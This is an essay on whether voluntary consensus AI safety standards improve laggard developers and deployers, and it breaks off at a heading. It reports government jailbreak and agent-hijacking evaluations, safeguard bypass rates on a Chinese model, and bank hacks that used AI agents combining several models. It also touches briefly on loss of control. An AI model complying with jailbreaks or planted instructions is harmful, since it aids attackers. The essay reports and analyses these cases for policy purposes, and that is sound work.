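# Consensus AI standards that do not bind the leading developers: the case for raising the floor

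## Consensus standards and the argument that they raise the floor

A consensus standard is a set of rules or guidelines that interested parties have agreed on under a recognised body's procedure. Firms can choose whether to follow it, unless a law or contract requires them to. Such standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join wireless networks and how factories manage their waste. Committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence since 2016. Because a committee can only agree on practices that experts already know, an AI standard tends to include little that is new to the most advanced developers. Supporters still think it is worth having because it can bring other firms up to the same practice. They call this "raising the floor", where the floor is the lowest level of safety practice among the firms in a field.

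### How a standard comes about

The formal definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the definition. Under this definition, a standard is a document that its makers have agreed on by consensus and a recognised body has approved. It gives rules, guidelines or characteristics that people can apply again and again to what they do or produce, and its aim is "the optimum degree of order" in a particular setting. The definition does not specify how demanding a standard must be, so a standard may describe excellent or merely ordinary practice.

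Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) defines the term as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important party, after a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, adds that committees often reach consensus through small changes that make a compromise possible. But an important party that keeps objecting can hold up a text, so the content tends towards what no such party will oppose.

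ISO is a network of national standards bodies, one per country, with 164 members in 2012 according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*. Experts draft the standards in more than 250 technical committees, and each national body decides whether to participate in a committee with a vote or observe without one. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, works on AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (June 2025), counted 45 participating and 25 observing countries in SC 42. American experts take part through a committee of INCITS, the US body for information technology standards. Cihon described this committee as open to any US national materially affected by the work, for a fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a separate series of AI standards.

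Participation in standards committees is open but uneven. Cihon found that in 2019 Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee. Six years later, experts told Roberts and Ziosi that some large technology companies were dominant and others, including OpenAI, were largely absent. One interviewee contrasted well-paid corporate staff who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

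ISO's voting rules set out a six-stage procedure. A proposal, usually from a national body, goes to a three-month vote, where it needs a simple majority of the participating members and at least five that will supply experts. A working group then writes drafts until its experts agree, and the parent committee comments on further drafts until its members agree. All ISO members may then vote, first for three months on a draft standard and then for two months on the final text. At both votes the text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, and ISO publishes the standard after it passes the second.

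Those three ballots alone take eight months. For the whole process up to publication, ISO (2020) offers committees tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, and an older ISO figure put the average at about three years. Members then review each standard at least every five years, which AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* says will probably be too long for AI. A new AI standard therefore reflects what experts could agree on a year or more earlier.

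ISO standards are voluntary because ISO is a non-governmental organisation with no power to compel anyone to follow them. ISO explains that a standard becomes mandatory only when a regulator writes it into law, and then only within that regulator's territory. Cihon lists softer pressures to comply: trade rules that push governments to base technical regulations on international standards, public purchasing conditions, multinational companies that demand compliance from their contractors, and the prospect of cheaper insurance or some protection in a lawsuit. Under the European Union's AI Act, a firm that follows designated European standards is presumed to comply with the law, though it may prove compliance some other way.

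### Standards that spread unprompted and standards that need a push

Whether a firm adopts a voluntary standard depends largely on who benefits when it does. Some standards make products work together, and a manufacturer that departs from them mostly hurts itself. A train cannot run on track of a different gauge, and a telephone that reaches only phones of the same model is worth little. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The parties may disagree over which standard to pick, but once they have picked one, they have little reason to leave it. Cihon calls standards of this kind network standards, and Roberts and Ziosi call them interconnectivity standards. Both accounts say that firms adopt them with little urging.

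Firms face a different incentive when a standard limits harm to other people. A factory that filters its waste pays for the filter, while the people downstream benefit. Suppose compliance costs a firm *c*, spares others harm *h*, and brings the firm a benefit *b*, such as a contract or a better reputation with regulators. Society gains whenever *h* is larger than *c*, but the firm, left alone, complies only when *b* is larger than *c*, regardless of *h*. Cihon models the case as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by defecting whatever the others do, and calls these enforced standards because an outside institution has to raise *b* or punish defection. Roberts and Ziosi likewise hold that such standards typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives.

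Most AI safety standards belong with the factory filter. One company's model seldom has to fit another's the way a train has to fit its track, so developers have little incentive to adopt a common standard on their own. The distinction is not always clear, though. Cihon classes ISO/IEC 27001, an information security management standard, as a network standard, alongside the quality-management standard that eases international contracting, whereas Roberts and Ziosi list it among the standards that limit harm. Both descriptions seem fair, because a customer who insists on a security certificate makes a safety measure a condition of sale. An AI standard that customers wrote into their contracts would likewise need less pressure from anyone else.

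Cihon's main example of a harm-limiting standard that firms did adopt is ISO 14001, for environmental management. In 2017 there were more than 360,000 certificates across 171 countries, though the whole process could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Firms gained reputation in return. Drawing on earlier work by political scientists, Cihon noted that ISO 14001 had spread sustainable practice to "middle-tier firms", which did not compete on being green. This is a small-scale version of the floor argument, made some years before anyone applied the phrase to AI standards. Cihon also observed that ISO 14001 had plainly not solved the larger environmental problems, and the number of certificates does not show how much the adopters changed.

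### The organisations in question

Leading AI developers have models at or near the highest capability that exists; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples. Fast followers reach the leaders' capability some months later. Smaller labs have far less money and staff than the leaders, and their models may or may not be close behind. Deployers are organisations that use a model, usually someone else's, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital that has software summarise patient notes.

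Baseline practice means the safety practices that a standard sets for every adopter, and a laggard is any firm that falls below that baseline, however capable its models are. A fast follower with superb engineers would be a laggard if it had no tests for dangerous capabilities, while a tiny lab that tested carefully would not. Even a leader could be a laggard on a particular practice. Supporters of the floor argument usually assume that the leaders are already above the baseline, but that assumption needs checking.

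### How the argument developed

Peter Cihon wrote the 2019 report at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, chiefly to persuade AI researchers that standards bodies deserved their time. In the recommendations, Cihon wrote that numerous labs around the world had advanced AI ambitions and "no focus on safety", citing a 2017 survey of such projects. Cihon argued that existing safety practices were tentative and incomplete but better than disregard, and that a standard could spread them to labs that had none.

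Cihon sketched how this might work. Before starting a piece of research, a team would complete a checklist with a precise specification of the system, the measures taken to make it robust, and the methods of assurance, meaning how the team would check and control the system's behaviour. Later versions could add outside certification and, for projects above some threshold of risk, monitoring of how much computing hardware the researchers used. Cihon also expected that people who went through a safety routine often enough would come to treat it as normal work. A software package could prompt a researcher with the checklist before allowing a model to train.

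Cihon acknowledged that it is harder to give firms a reason to standardise an activity the further it is from ordinary market transactions, so a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the field. The report's arguments were based on precedents from environmental management, cybersecurity and industrial safety, and no AI standard was old enough to have a track record.

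A few years later O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They proposed that experts identify the measures that make catastrophic AI failures less likely, and that someone, perhaps the legislature, then make sure the most advanced developers adopted them. Privately written standards mattered because American law often borrows them. The three also thought standards would be useful without legislation. An established standard gives outsiders a "normative 'floor'" against which to judge a developer. It also makes good practice easier, since a firm can look up a method instead of inventing one, and specialists who learn the standard in one place can apply it in another.

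A comment beneath the post narrowed the claim. The commenter is anonymous but calls the 2019 report "my initial report", which points to Cihon. Cihon wrote that it is difficult for standards "to influence the vanguard". They are most useful for spreading best practice from the vanguard, where it originates, to everyone else, "and thus raising the safety floor". Cihon saw that this was a problem for anyone hoping to use standards for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend. Using standards that way might be possible, but it would depart from the usual path of standardisation. The best-known limit on the case for AI standards therefore comes from one of its earliest advocates, who based it on how standards ordinarily work.

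In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, responded to Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer treats safety as a selling point and rivals have to match it (Adler, 2025). He granted that competition fixes some faults, especially those that annoy customers. But pressure to be safer can work slowly, and it does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. For example, Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published one. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Adler concluded that the field must also "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices.

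Adler's minimum is a requirement, whereas a developer that is content to trail in a race to the top can just as easily decline a voluntary standard. Adler's floor is also narrower than Cihon's because it covers developers of frontier AI but not the much larger population of deployers. The post gives good reason to want a floor, but also reason to doubt that voluntary adoption will produce one.

Roberts and Ziosi conducted the fullest study of what formal standards bodies can do for advanced AI. They held 50 semi-structured interviews with people who write standards, people who adopt them in government and business, and people who work in rival institutions such as industry consortia. They chose a varied group partly because people who make standards have a stake in making more of them. One interviewee said that some of them see every problem as one for ISO to solve. The study focused on fairness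 in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, such as how to stop a model from favouring job applicants with typically male names. Roberts and Ziosi chose this case because it is a fairly mature policy question that the new models had made harder.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses to the slowness of the formal bodies. The first is to replace them with newer, quicker organisations, as happened with the internet, where ISO's efforts had little success. But firms wanted internet standards because they make systems work together. The incentive is weaker for standards that limit harm, and the formal bodies have links to governments and an established certification system. The second response, speeding up the formal bodies, would weaken the consensus procedure and still leave them slower than a consortium. Roberts and Ziosi prefer the third, a division of labour. Formal bodies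 would handle "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems that suit general rules on process and management. Consortia and government AI safety institutes would write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" matters, such as the newest methods of testing models.

This is careful expert opinion, and it is better evidence of what the institutions are good at than of what standards achieve. Roberts and Ziosi say their case was not meant to be representative. Fairness is an awkward subject for a technical committee because people disagree about what counts as fair and the law differs between countries. A standard on securing model files against theft might be easier to develop. Their conclusion about speed seems safer to apply to other subjects, since the ballots take equally long whatever the subject.

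"Trailing-edge" describes problems, not firms. To get from their conclusion to the floor argument, one has to add the plausible empirical claim that many organisations have not yet done things that are settled among experts.

### The argument as premises

The case for a standard that requires nothing new of the leading developers rests on five claims, and evidence could count against each of them.

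1. Some firms are below baseline practice.
2. Those firms carry a real share of the total risk from AI.
3. Adopting the standard changes what a firm does, and does not merely certify firms that already behaved well.
4. The standard reaches the firms below the baseline, so that they and not only their better-run competitors adopt it.
5. The standard does not make the leaders worse, for instance by giving them a respectable reason to do less.

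The middle claims multiply, which makes the argument more fragile than it sounds. Let *s* be the share of total risk carried by firms below the baseline, *r* the fraction of that share carried by firms the standard reaches, and *e* the proportion by which adoption cuts an adopter's risk. If risks simply add up, total risk falls by *s* × *r* × *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms below the baseline carry a fifth of the risk, the standard reaches 30 per cent of that share, and adoption cuts each adopter's risk by a quarter. Total risk then falls by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent. If the standard also made the firms behind the other 80 per cent of the risk slightly laxer, so that their part grew by 2 per cent, that would add 1.6 per cent to the total and more than offset the reduction.

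Real values could be far more favourable, and reducing a very large risk by 1.5 per cent may be well worth the cost of a committee. But proving that laggards exist, the easiest of the five things to show, does little by itself to support the case, because the benefit is close to zero if any of *s*, *r* or *e* is.

The standard reply to the second premise is that the leading developers determine the gravest risks, because new dangerous capabilities appear first in their models. A floor that these developers already exceed would leave those risks unchanged.

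Standards also provide a common vocabulary, a benefit that does not depend on most of the steps in this argument. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines basic terms for AI so that developers, auditors and regulators can mean the same thing by the same word. Cihon classes terminology with the network standards. Every user, including the leading developers, gains as others adopt the same terms, so firms have their own reasons to adopt them. Cihon also hoped that agreed definitions and measurements would lay the groundwork for stricter agreements later, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer supplied the framework for the Montreal Protocol. A standard could serve that purpose even if no lagging developer changed its conduct after reading it.

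## Finding who falls below baseline practice, and by how much

The first premise of the floor argument is that some firms fall below baseline practice. Anyone can check this by listing the practices, scoring each firm on them, and then asking why some firms score low.

A reasonable list of baseline practices for developers has five items: testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon; protecting model weights (the model's trained parameters) against theft; reporting serious incidents to the authorities; publishing a safety framework; and letting outsiders assess their safety work. Deployers need a different list because some of these items don't apply to them. A hospital that rents a chatbot, for example, has no weights to protect.

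How much a standard helps a low-scoring firm depends on why it scored low. A standard helps most when a firm does not know about a practice or how to carry it out, because the standard describes the method. It helps somewhat when a firm knows what to do but lacks the money or staff, because using a ready-made procedure is cheaper than inventing one, though the cost of an audit offsets some of the savings. A firm that knows the practice and can afford it but does not want it will decline a voluntary standard.

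### Two scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, its staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent every firm a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, using fixed standards but deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the results on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

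Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. Meta scored 1.32. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.88 and 0.87. The other three, America's xAI with 0.65, China's DeepSeek with 0.47 and France's Mistral with 0.33, failed. These three companies come from three continents, so nationality is a poor guide to who is below the baseline.

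Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, relied less on expert judgement. The White House had obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

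The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 and Apple lowest at 13.3. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. Inflection's score supports this. The smaller developer signed in July alongside the leaders but scored only 36.7 per cent, below the September average, while the other six July signatories averaged 74.4. The kind of firm seems to matter more than when it signed. Companies with the same eight commitments ended up as much as 70 percentage points apart, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a shared text to produce shared practice.

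### The spread on three practices

Overall scores hide variation between practices, so it helps to look at a few separately. Incident reporting is hard to isolate because the Future of Life Institute grades it together with nine other indicators of openness. The closest measure in the White House scores is sharing non-public information with government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown they did. Testing, frameworks and weight protection are easier to compare. In the table, "middle" means the median firm.

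| Practice | Scored by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, including dangerous-capability tests | Future of Life Institute, nine firms | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | D- (xAI) | F (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral) |
| Safety framework | Future of Life Institute, nine firms | B- (Anthropic) | D (xAI) | F (DeepSeek, Mistral) |
| Protection of model weights | Wang and colleagues, 16 firms | 67% (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft) | 0% | 0% (11 firms) |

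The evidence sheets the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers show what the grades mean in practice. For biological and chemical risk, Anthropic had nine biology and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, gave the model long virology tasks, and tested whether it could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Anthropic then reported whether the model had crossed the thresholds in the company's framework. xAI ran Grok 4.1 through sets of questions on laboratory protocols, gene cloning and dual-use chemistry, and compared the results with those of people and other models. But its documentation did not assign the model a risk level, and the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Mistral's documentation for Mistral Large 3 mentioned no such tests.

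Mistral and xAI therefore fall short of the leaders in different ways. Mistral has not published any tests, while xAI has tests whose results don't lead to any action. A standard that asked developers only to test their models and publish the results would require something new of the four firms at the bottom, but xAI would have to change very little.

Five of the nine firms have published a framework, including xAI, which would therefore pass a standard that required only publication. xAI got a D because its framework doesn't name anyone with authority to decide and sets up no body to audit or oversee the decisions.

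Scores for weight protection are distributed differently. Wang and colleagues used three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The three best companies each met two. Eleven of the 16 met none, so the median company scored the same as the worst. If these scores reflect real security, a standard could improve weight protection a great deal, but it is very uncertain that they do.

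### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they did not find sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments asked companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others without telling anyone. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish details of their security, because those details would help attackers. Some zeros also reflect commitments that did not suit the company, since several signatories largely do not develop their own models.

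Other companies gained points they had done little to earn. Four of the 30 indicators concerned labelling AI-generated sound and images. The eight companies that made no models for generating either still received all four points, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

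The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same difficulty. Its staff cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, have to assume that official reports are truthful, and do not assess how well firms protect their model weights, because firms so rarely disclose this. The five firms that answered its survey have the five highest overall scores. Careful firms may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit, and the institute counts participation itself as an indicator.

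For these reasons, the scorecards probably exaggerate the gap between open and secretive firms. They can also overrate a firm that has good documents but weak enforcement. Neither scorecard includes enough information to work out how large either error is.

### Testing the models themselves

A more direct approach is to test the models instead of relying on what their makers have written. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done this for several Chinese models. Its parent agency, NIST, has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These tests cover only a small part of baseline practice, mainly how well a model's safeguards hold, but a firm can't improve its score by publishing another policy.

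The widest gap comes from an old test, NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents (versions that carry out tasks with software tools) built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them.

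Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, with American models running their public safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to react more to a stated bad purpose than to the dangerous work itself. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked an agent built on GLM-5.2.

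Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, so the exercise does not show how much better those safeguards are than Kimi K3's.

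CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals altogether, and describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. A developer that releases its weights cannot recall them, so its most important safety practice is testing before release. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which release open-weight models, each received an F for risk assessment.

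### Small labs and deployers

These measurements leave out most of the firms that the floor argument is about. The Future of Life Institute selects developers mainly for the capability of their models, yet its nine do not include Moonshot AI. Wang and colleagues scored companies that had volunteered commitments to the White House. An obscure lab with a dozen staff is on neither list, and its practices could be worse than Mistral's.

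Evidence on deployers is even thinner. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report is a partisan document about Chinese competition and does not measure safety practice, but it points to a basic problem, since a company that cannot say which models it runs is unlikely to have checked them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability, which are among the properties that matter most when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan.

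The White House scores include a few companies that mostly build business software around AI, such as Salesforce (50.0 per cent) and Palantir (36.7 per cent). Their scores are a poor guide to deployers in general, because both are large technology companies that chose to sign, and the rubric covers matters such as weight security that may hardly apply to them.

A useful survey would take a random sample of organisations and ask questions whose answers an outsider could verify. Does the organisation keep a list of the AI systems it uses? Did anyone test each system on the organisation's own cases before staff relied on it? Who can switch it off, and where do staff report a failure? Without such answers, the claim that many deployers fall below the baseline is a plausible guess, and how far below they fall is unknown.

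### Firms that cannot comply and firms that will not

Ignorance explains little about the low scores in the AI Safety Index, since the summer edition is the fourth, every firm received the survey, and anyone can copy the leaders' public frameworks. Lack of means is only a slightly better explanation. The Future of Life Institute lists improvements that each firm could make with "relatively modest effort", and the first item for all four firms without a safety framework is to publish one. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value had reached about $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. Apple, which scored lowest on the White House commitments, is one of the richest companies in the world, although it had signed them only five months before the cut-off.

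The remaining explanation, unwillingness, seems to fit Mistral and xAI best. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leadership consistently plays down the risks of advanced AI and at times dismisses them. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey. Another document describing good practice is unlikely to change either firm's mind, but a customer or regulator who insisted on good practice might.

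The Chinese developers are harder to classify. Reviewers criticised DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for leaving safety strategy to the government, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity". But a firm that waits for official guidance may well follow it when it comes. The Future of Life Institute explains that China's recommended national standards are legally voluntary, but firms widely adopt them because regulators refer to them when judging compliance with binding rules. In mid-2026 no Chinese national standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly covered risk assessment for the most advanced models. The same firms might ignore a document from an international committee but adopt its contents if a Chinese regulator endorsed them.

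Z.ai has also changed its conduct since the index's cut-off. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added safeguards and would restrict the sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The safeguards appear to have been weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so their comparison needs confirmation from someone who does not sell a rival product. NIST records that Z.ai has also released the model's weights, and restrictions on Z.ai's own service do not bind people who download them. Still, a firm that tries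 to build safeguards and does it badly is a better candidate for a standard than one that does not try, because a written test method could expose the weakness before release.

Small labs and ordinary deployers, which may have nobody whose job is AI safety, are much more likely to lack knowledge or means. A standard would probably help these organisations most, but there is the least evidence about them. The best-documented laggards are well-funded developers that already know what the leaders do.

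### Where the leaders fall short too

The leading developers also fall below any reasonable baseline on some practices. The Future of Life Institute found that no developer had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, on the flagship models the institute graded. Almost no firm had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and the reviewers noted that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a formal audit. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and the company also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

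Nearly all nine firms in the index, including the leaders, would therefore have to change their practices to meet a standard that required independent review of safety evaluations. That would much weaken the objection that a floor leaves the most advanced developers untouched. But it would be harder to agree on, since large developers with staff on the committees could delay it. A committee is more likely to settle on practices the leaders already follow, such as running some dangerous-capability tests and publishing a framework. Four of the nine firms fall below that standard: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

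## Estimating how much of the risk comes from followers and deployers

How much the firms below such a standard matter depends on their share of the total risk, *s* in the earlier formula. Nobody has measured this share for AI, and it differs by type of harm. A single careless firm can cause some disasters, while other harms build up from thousands of small failures. An idea from the economics of public goods distinguishes these cases and helps show where a floor would be useful.

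### Weakest link, best shot and sum

A public good benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Flood protection is an example. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available to a community was the sum of what its members contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible and matter in practice. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the individual contributions and *X* is the amount everyone ends up with, the rules are:

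- sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *X* = the smallest of the contributions
- best shot: *X* = the largest of the contributions

The usual illustration of the weakest-link rule is a low island where each household builds the sea wall along its own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising the highest wall protects nobody. The search for a vaccine is closer to the best-shot rule. If several laboratories try, everyone can use the best result, and the worst result hardly matters.

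Raising the lowest contribution helps most under the weakest-link rule, in proportion to the increase under the sum rule, and not at all under the best-shot rule.

The rule also affects whether people contribute voluntarily. In theory, free riding (leaving others to contribute) should be most common under best shot and least common under the weakest-link rule, where whoever contributes least can see that the total depends on them. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed these predictions. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because a developer with poor safeguards, like the factory without a filter, may suffer very little of the harm it causes.

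### Which rule fits which hazard

For AI, the contribution is the care each firm takes, and the public good is everyone's safety. The rule can vary widely between hazards, as four examples show.

| Hazard | Whose conduct decides the outcome | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a capable model | The developer with the poorest safeguards, among those whose models are good enough for the task | Weakest link |
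| Theft of model weights | The developer with the poorest security, among those whose weights are worth stealing | Weakest link, within a small group |
| Everyday deployment failures | Every deployer, in proportion to how much it relies on AI | Sum |
| Loss of control of the most capable system | The developer of that system | One firm at the top decides, as under best shot |

A person who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that is capable enough and will help, and a model slightly behind the leaders can be capable enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. This fits CAISI's results, in which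 the model mostly refused only openly malicious requests. If GLM-5.2 is capable enough for a planned attack, stronger refusals in Claude will not prevent it.

Thieves have the most to gain from stealing the leading developers' weights, but a fast follower whose model is nearly as good and whose security is worse might be an easier target. A minimum security standard could therefore help at a handful of companies. It would do little at a developer such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

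The harm adds up from everyday failures, such as a chatbot that promises a refund the company does not offer or software that leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary. A hospital that tests its software properly protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do, so a standard can be useful even if many deployers ignore it.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. If only the most capable system could do this, the firm that built it would determine the whole risk. This only partly resembles a true best-shot rule, under which the most careful firm would protect everybody, because the most capable firm may not be careful. Once several firms have systems that could escape control, any one of them can cause the disaster, and the hazard follows the weakest-link rule.

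AI safety has some best-shot goods, such as a reliable method for keeping a system under control. One laboratory could invent such a method and publish it for everyone. Raising the floor would not help anyone invent it, though a standard could later help spread it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four developers, each with some chance of causing severe harm in a given year, and that these chances are independent, so that one firm's disaster makes another's no more or less likely. Developer *i* causes harm with probability *p*ᵢ and avoids it with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. The chance that all of them avoid it is the product of those numbers, so the chance of at least one disaster is

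*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄).

As an invented example, suppose the leader's chance is 2 per cent and each of three followers' is 1 per cent. Then *P* = 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 4.9 per cent. If a standard halves the risk at each follower, *P* = 1 − 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995, or 3.5 per cent. Total risk falls by about 30 per cent without any change at the leader.

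If the leader's chance is instead 4 per cent and each follower's is 0.2 per cent, the same halving lowers the total from 4.6 to 4.3 per cent, a relative cut of only about 6 per cent.

| Leading developers | Three followers | Total risk | Total after followers halve theirs | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2% | 1% each | 4.9% | 3.5% | 30% |
| One at 4% | 0.2% each | 4.6% | 4.3% | 6% |
| Three at 2% each | 1% each | 8.7% | 7.3% | 16% |

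The first two totals are almost the same, yet the floor is worth about five times as much in the first case. For chances this small, the formula gives nearly the same answer as adding the percentages. The followers contribute three of the five percentage points in the first case, so *s* is about 60 per cent, and halving their contribution removes about 30 per cent of the total risk. In the second case they contribute 0.6 of 4.6 points, so *s* is about 13 per cent, and halving their contribution removes about 6.5 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is overall and still disagree about the value of a standard.

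The third case assumes three leading developers instead of one because the top developers are close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to them than any Gemini model had been since February. The followers' improvement is as large as it is with one leader, but it is a smaller share of the total.

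The example also treats all severe harms as equal. If a disaster at the leader would do ten times as much damage as one at a follower, the leader's expected harm in the first case is 2 × 10 = 20 units, against 3 for all the followers combined, and the followers' share drops from 60 to 13 per cent. Anyone who expects the worst outcomes to come only from the most capable systems can accept the first set of probabilities and still see little value in a floor.

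### Risks that overlap

Multiplying the chances is correct only if they are independent, and for misuse they probably are not. Suppose the followers' entire risk comes from one criminal group, which has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year and would succeed with any of the three models. The followers then add a single 1 per cent chance, not three, and the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 3.0 per cent. If all the followers improve enough to halve the group's chance of success, the total falls to 2.5 per cent. That is a cut of 16 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the chances were independent.

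The benefit falls to zero if only two of the three followers adopt the standard, because the group uses the third model. If the risks were independent, two adopters would deliver about two-thirds of the benefit. Using the fraction *r* in the earlier formula assumes that the benefit grows in proportion to the share of risk reached, which isn't true under the weakest-link rule.

A series of attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 partly fits this pattern. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the attacks reached at least seven financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker combined ARTEX, a Chinese tool that probes networks for weaknesses on its own, with the models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Lee (2026) adds in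 *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that these ran in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

All three of those model developers scored poorly in the AI Safety Index. Better safeguards in one model would have done little to hinder an attacker who had all three. But CrowdStrike's account does not establish that each model could have done the job alone, and the set-up also included a leading developer's tool. The case supports the idea that attackers mix and switch models, but it does not show how much harm a higher floor would have prevented.

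### Why followers arrive soon after the leaders

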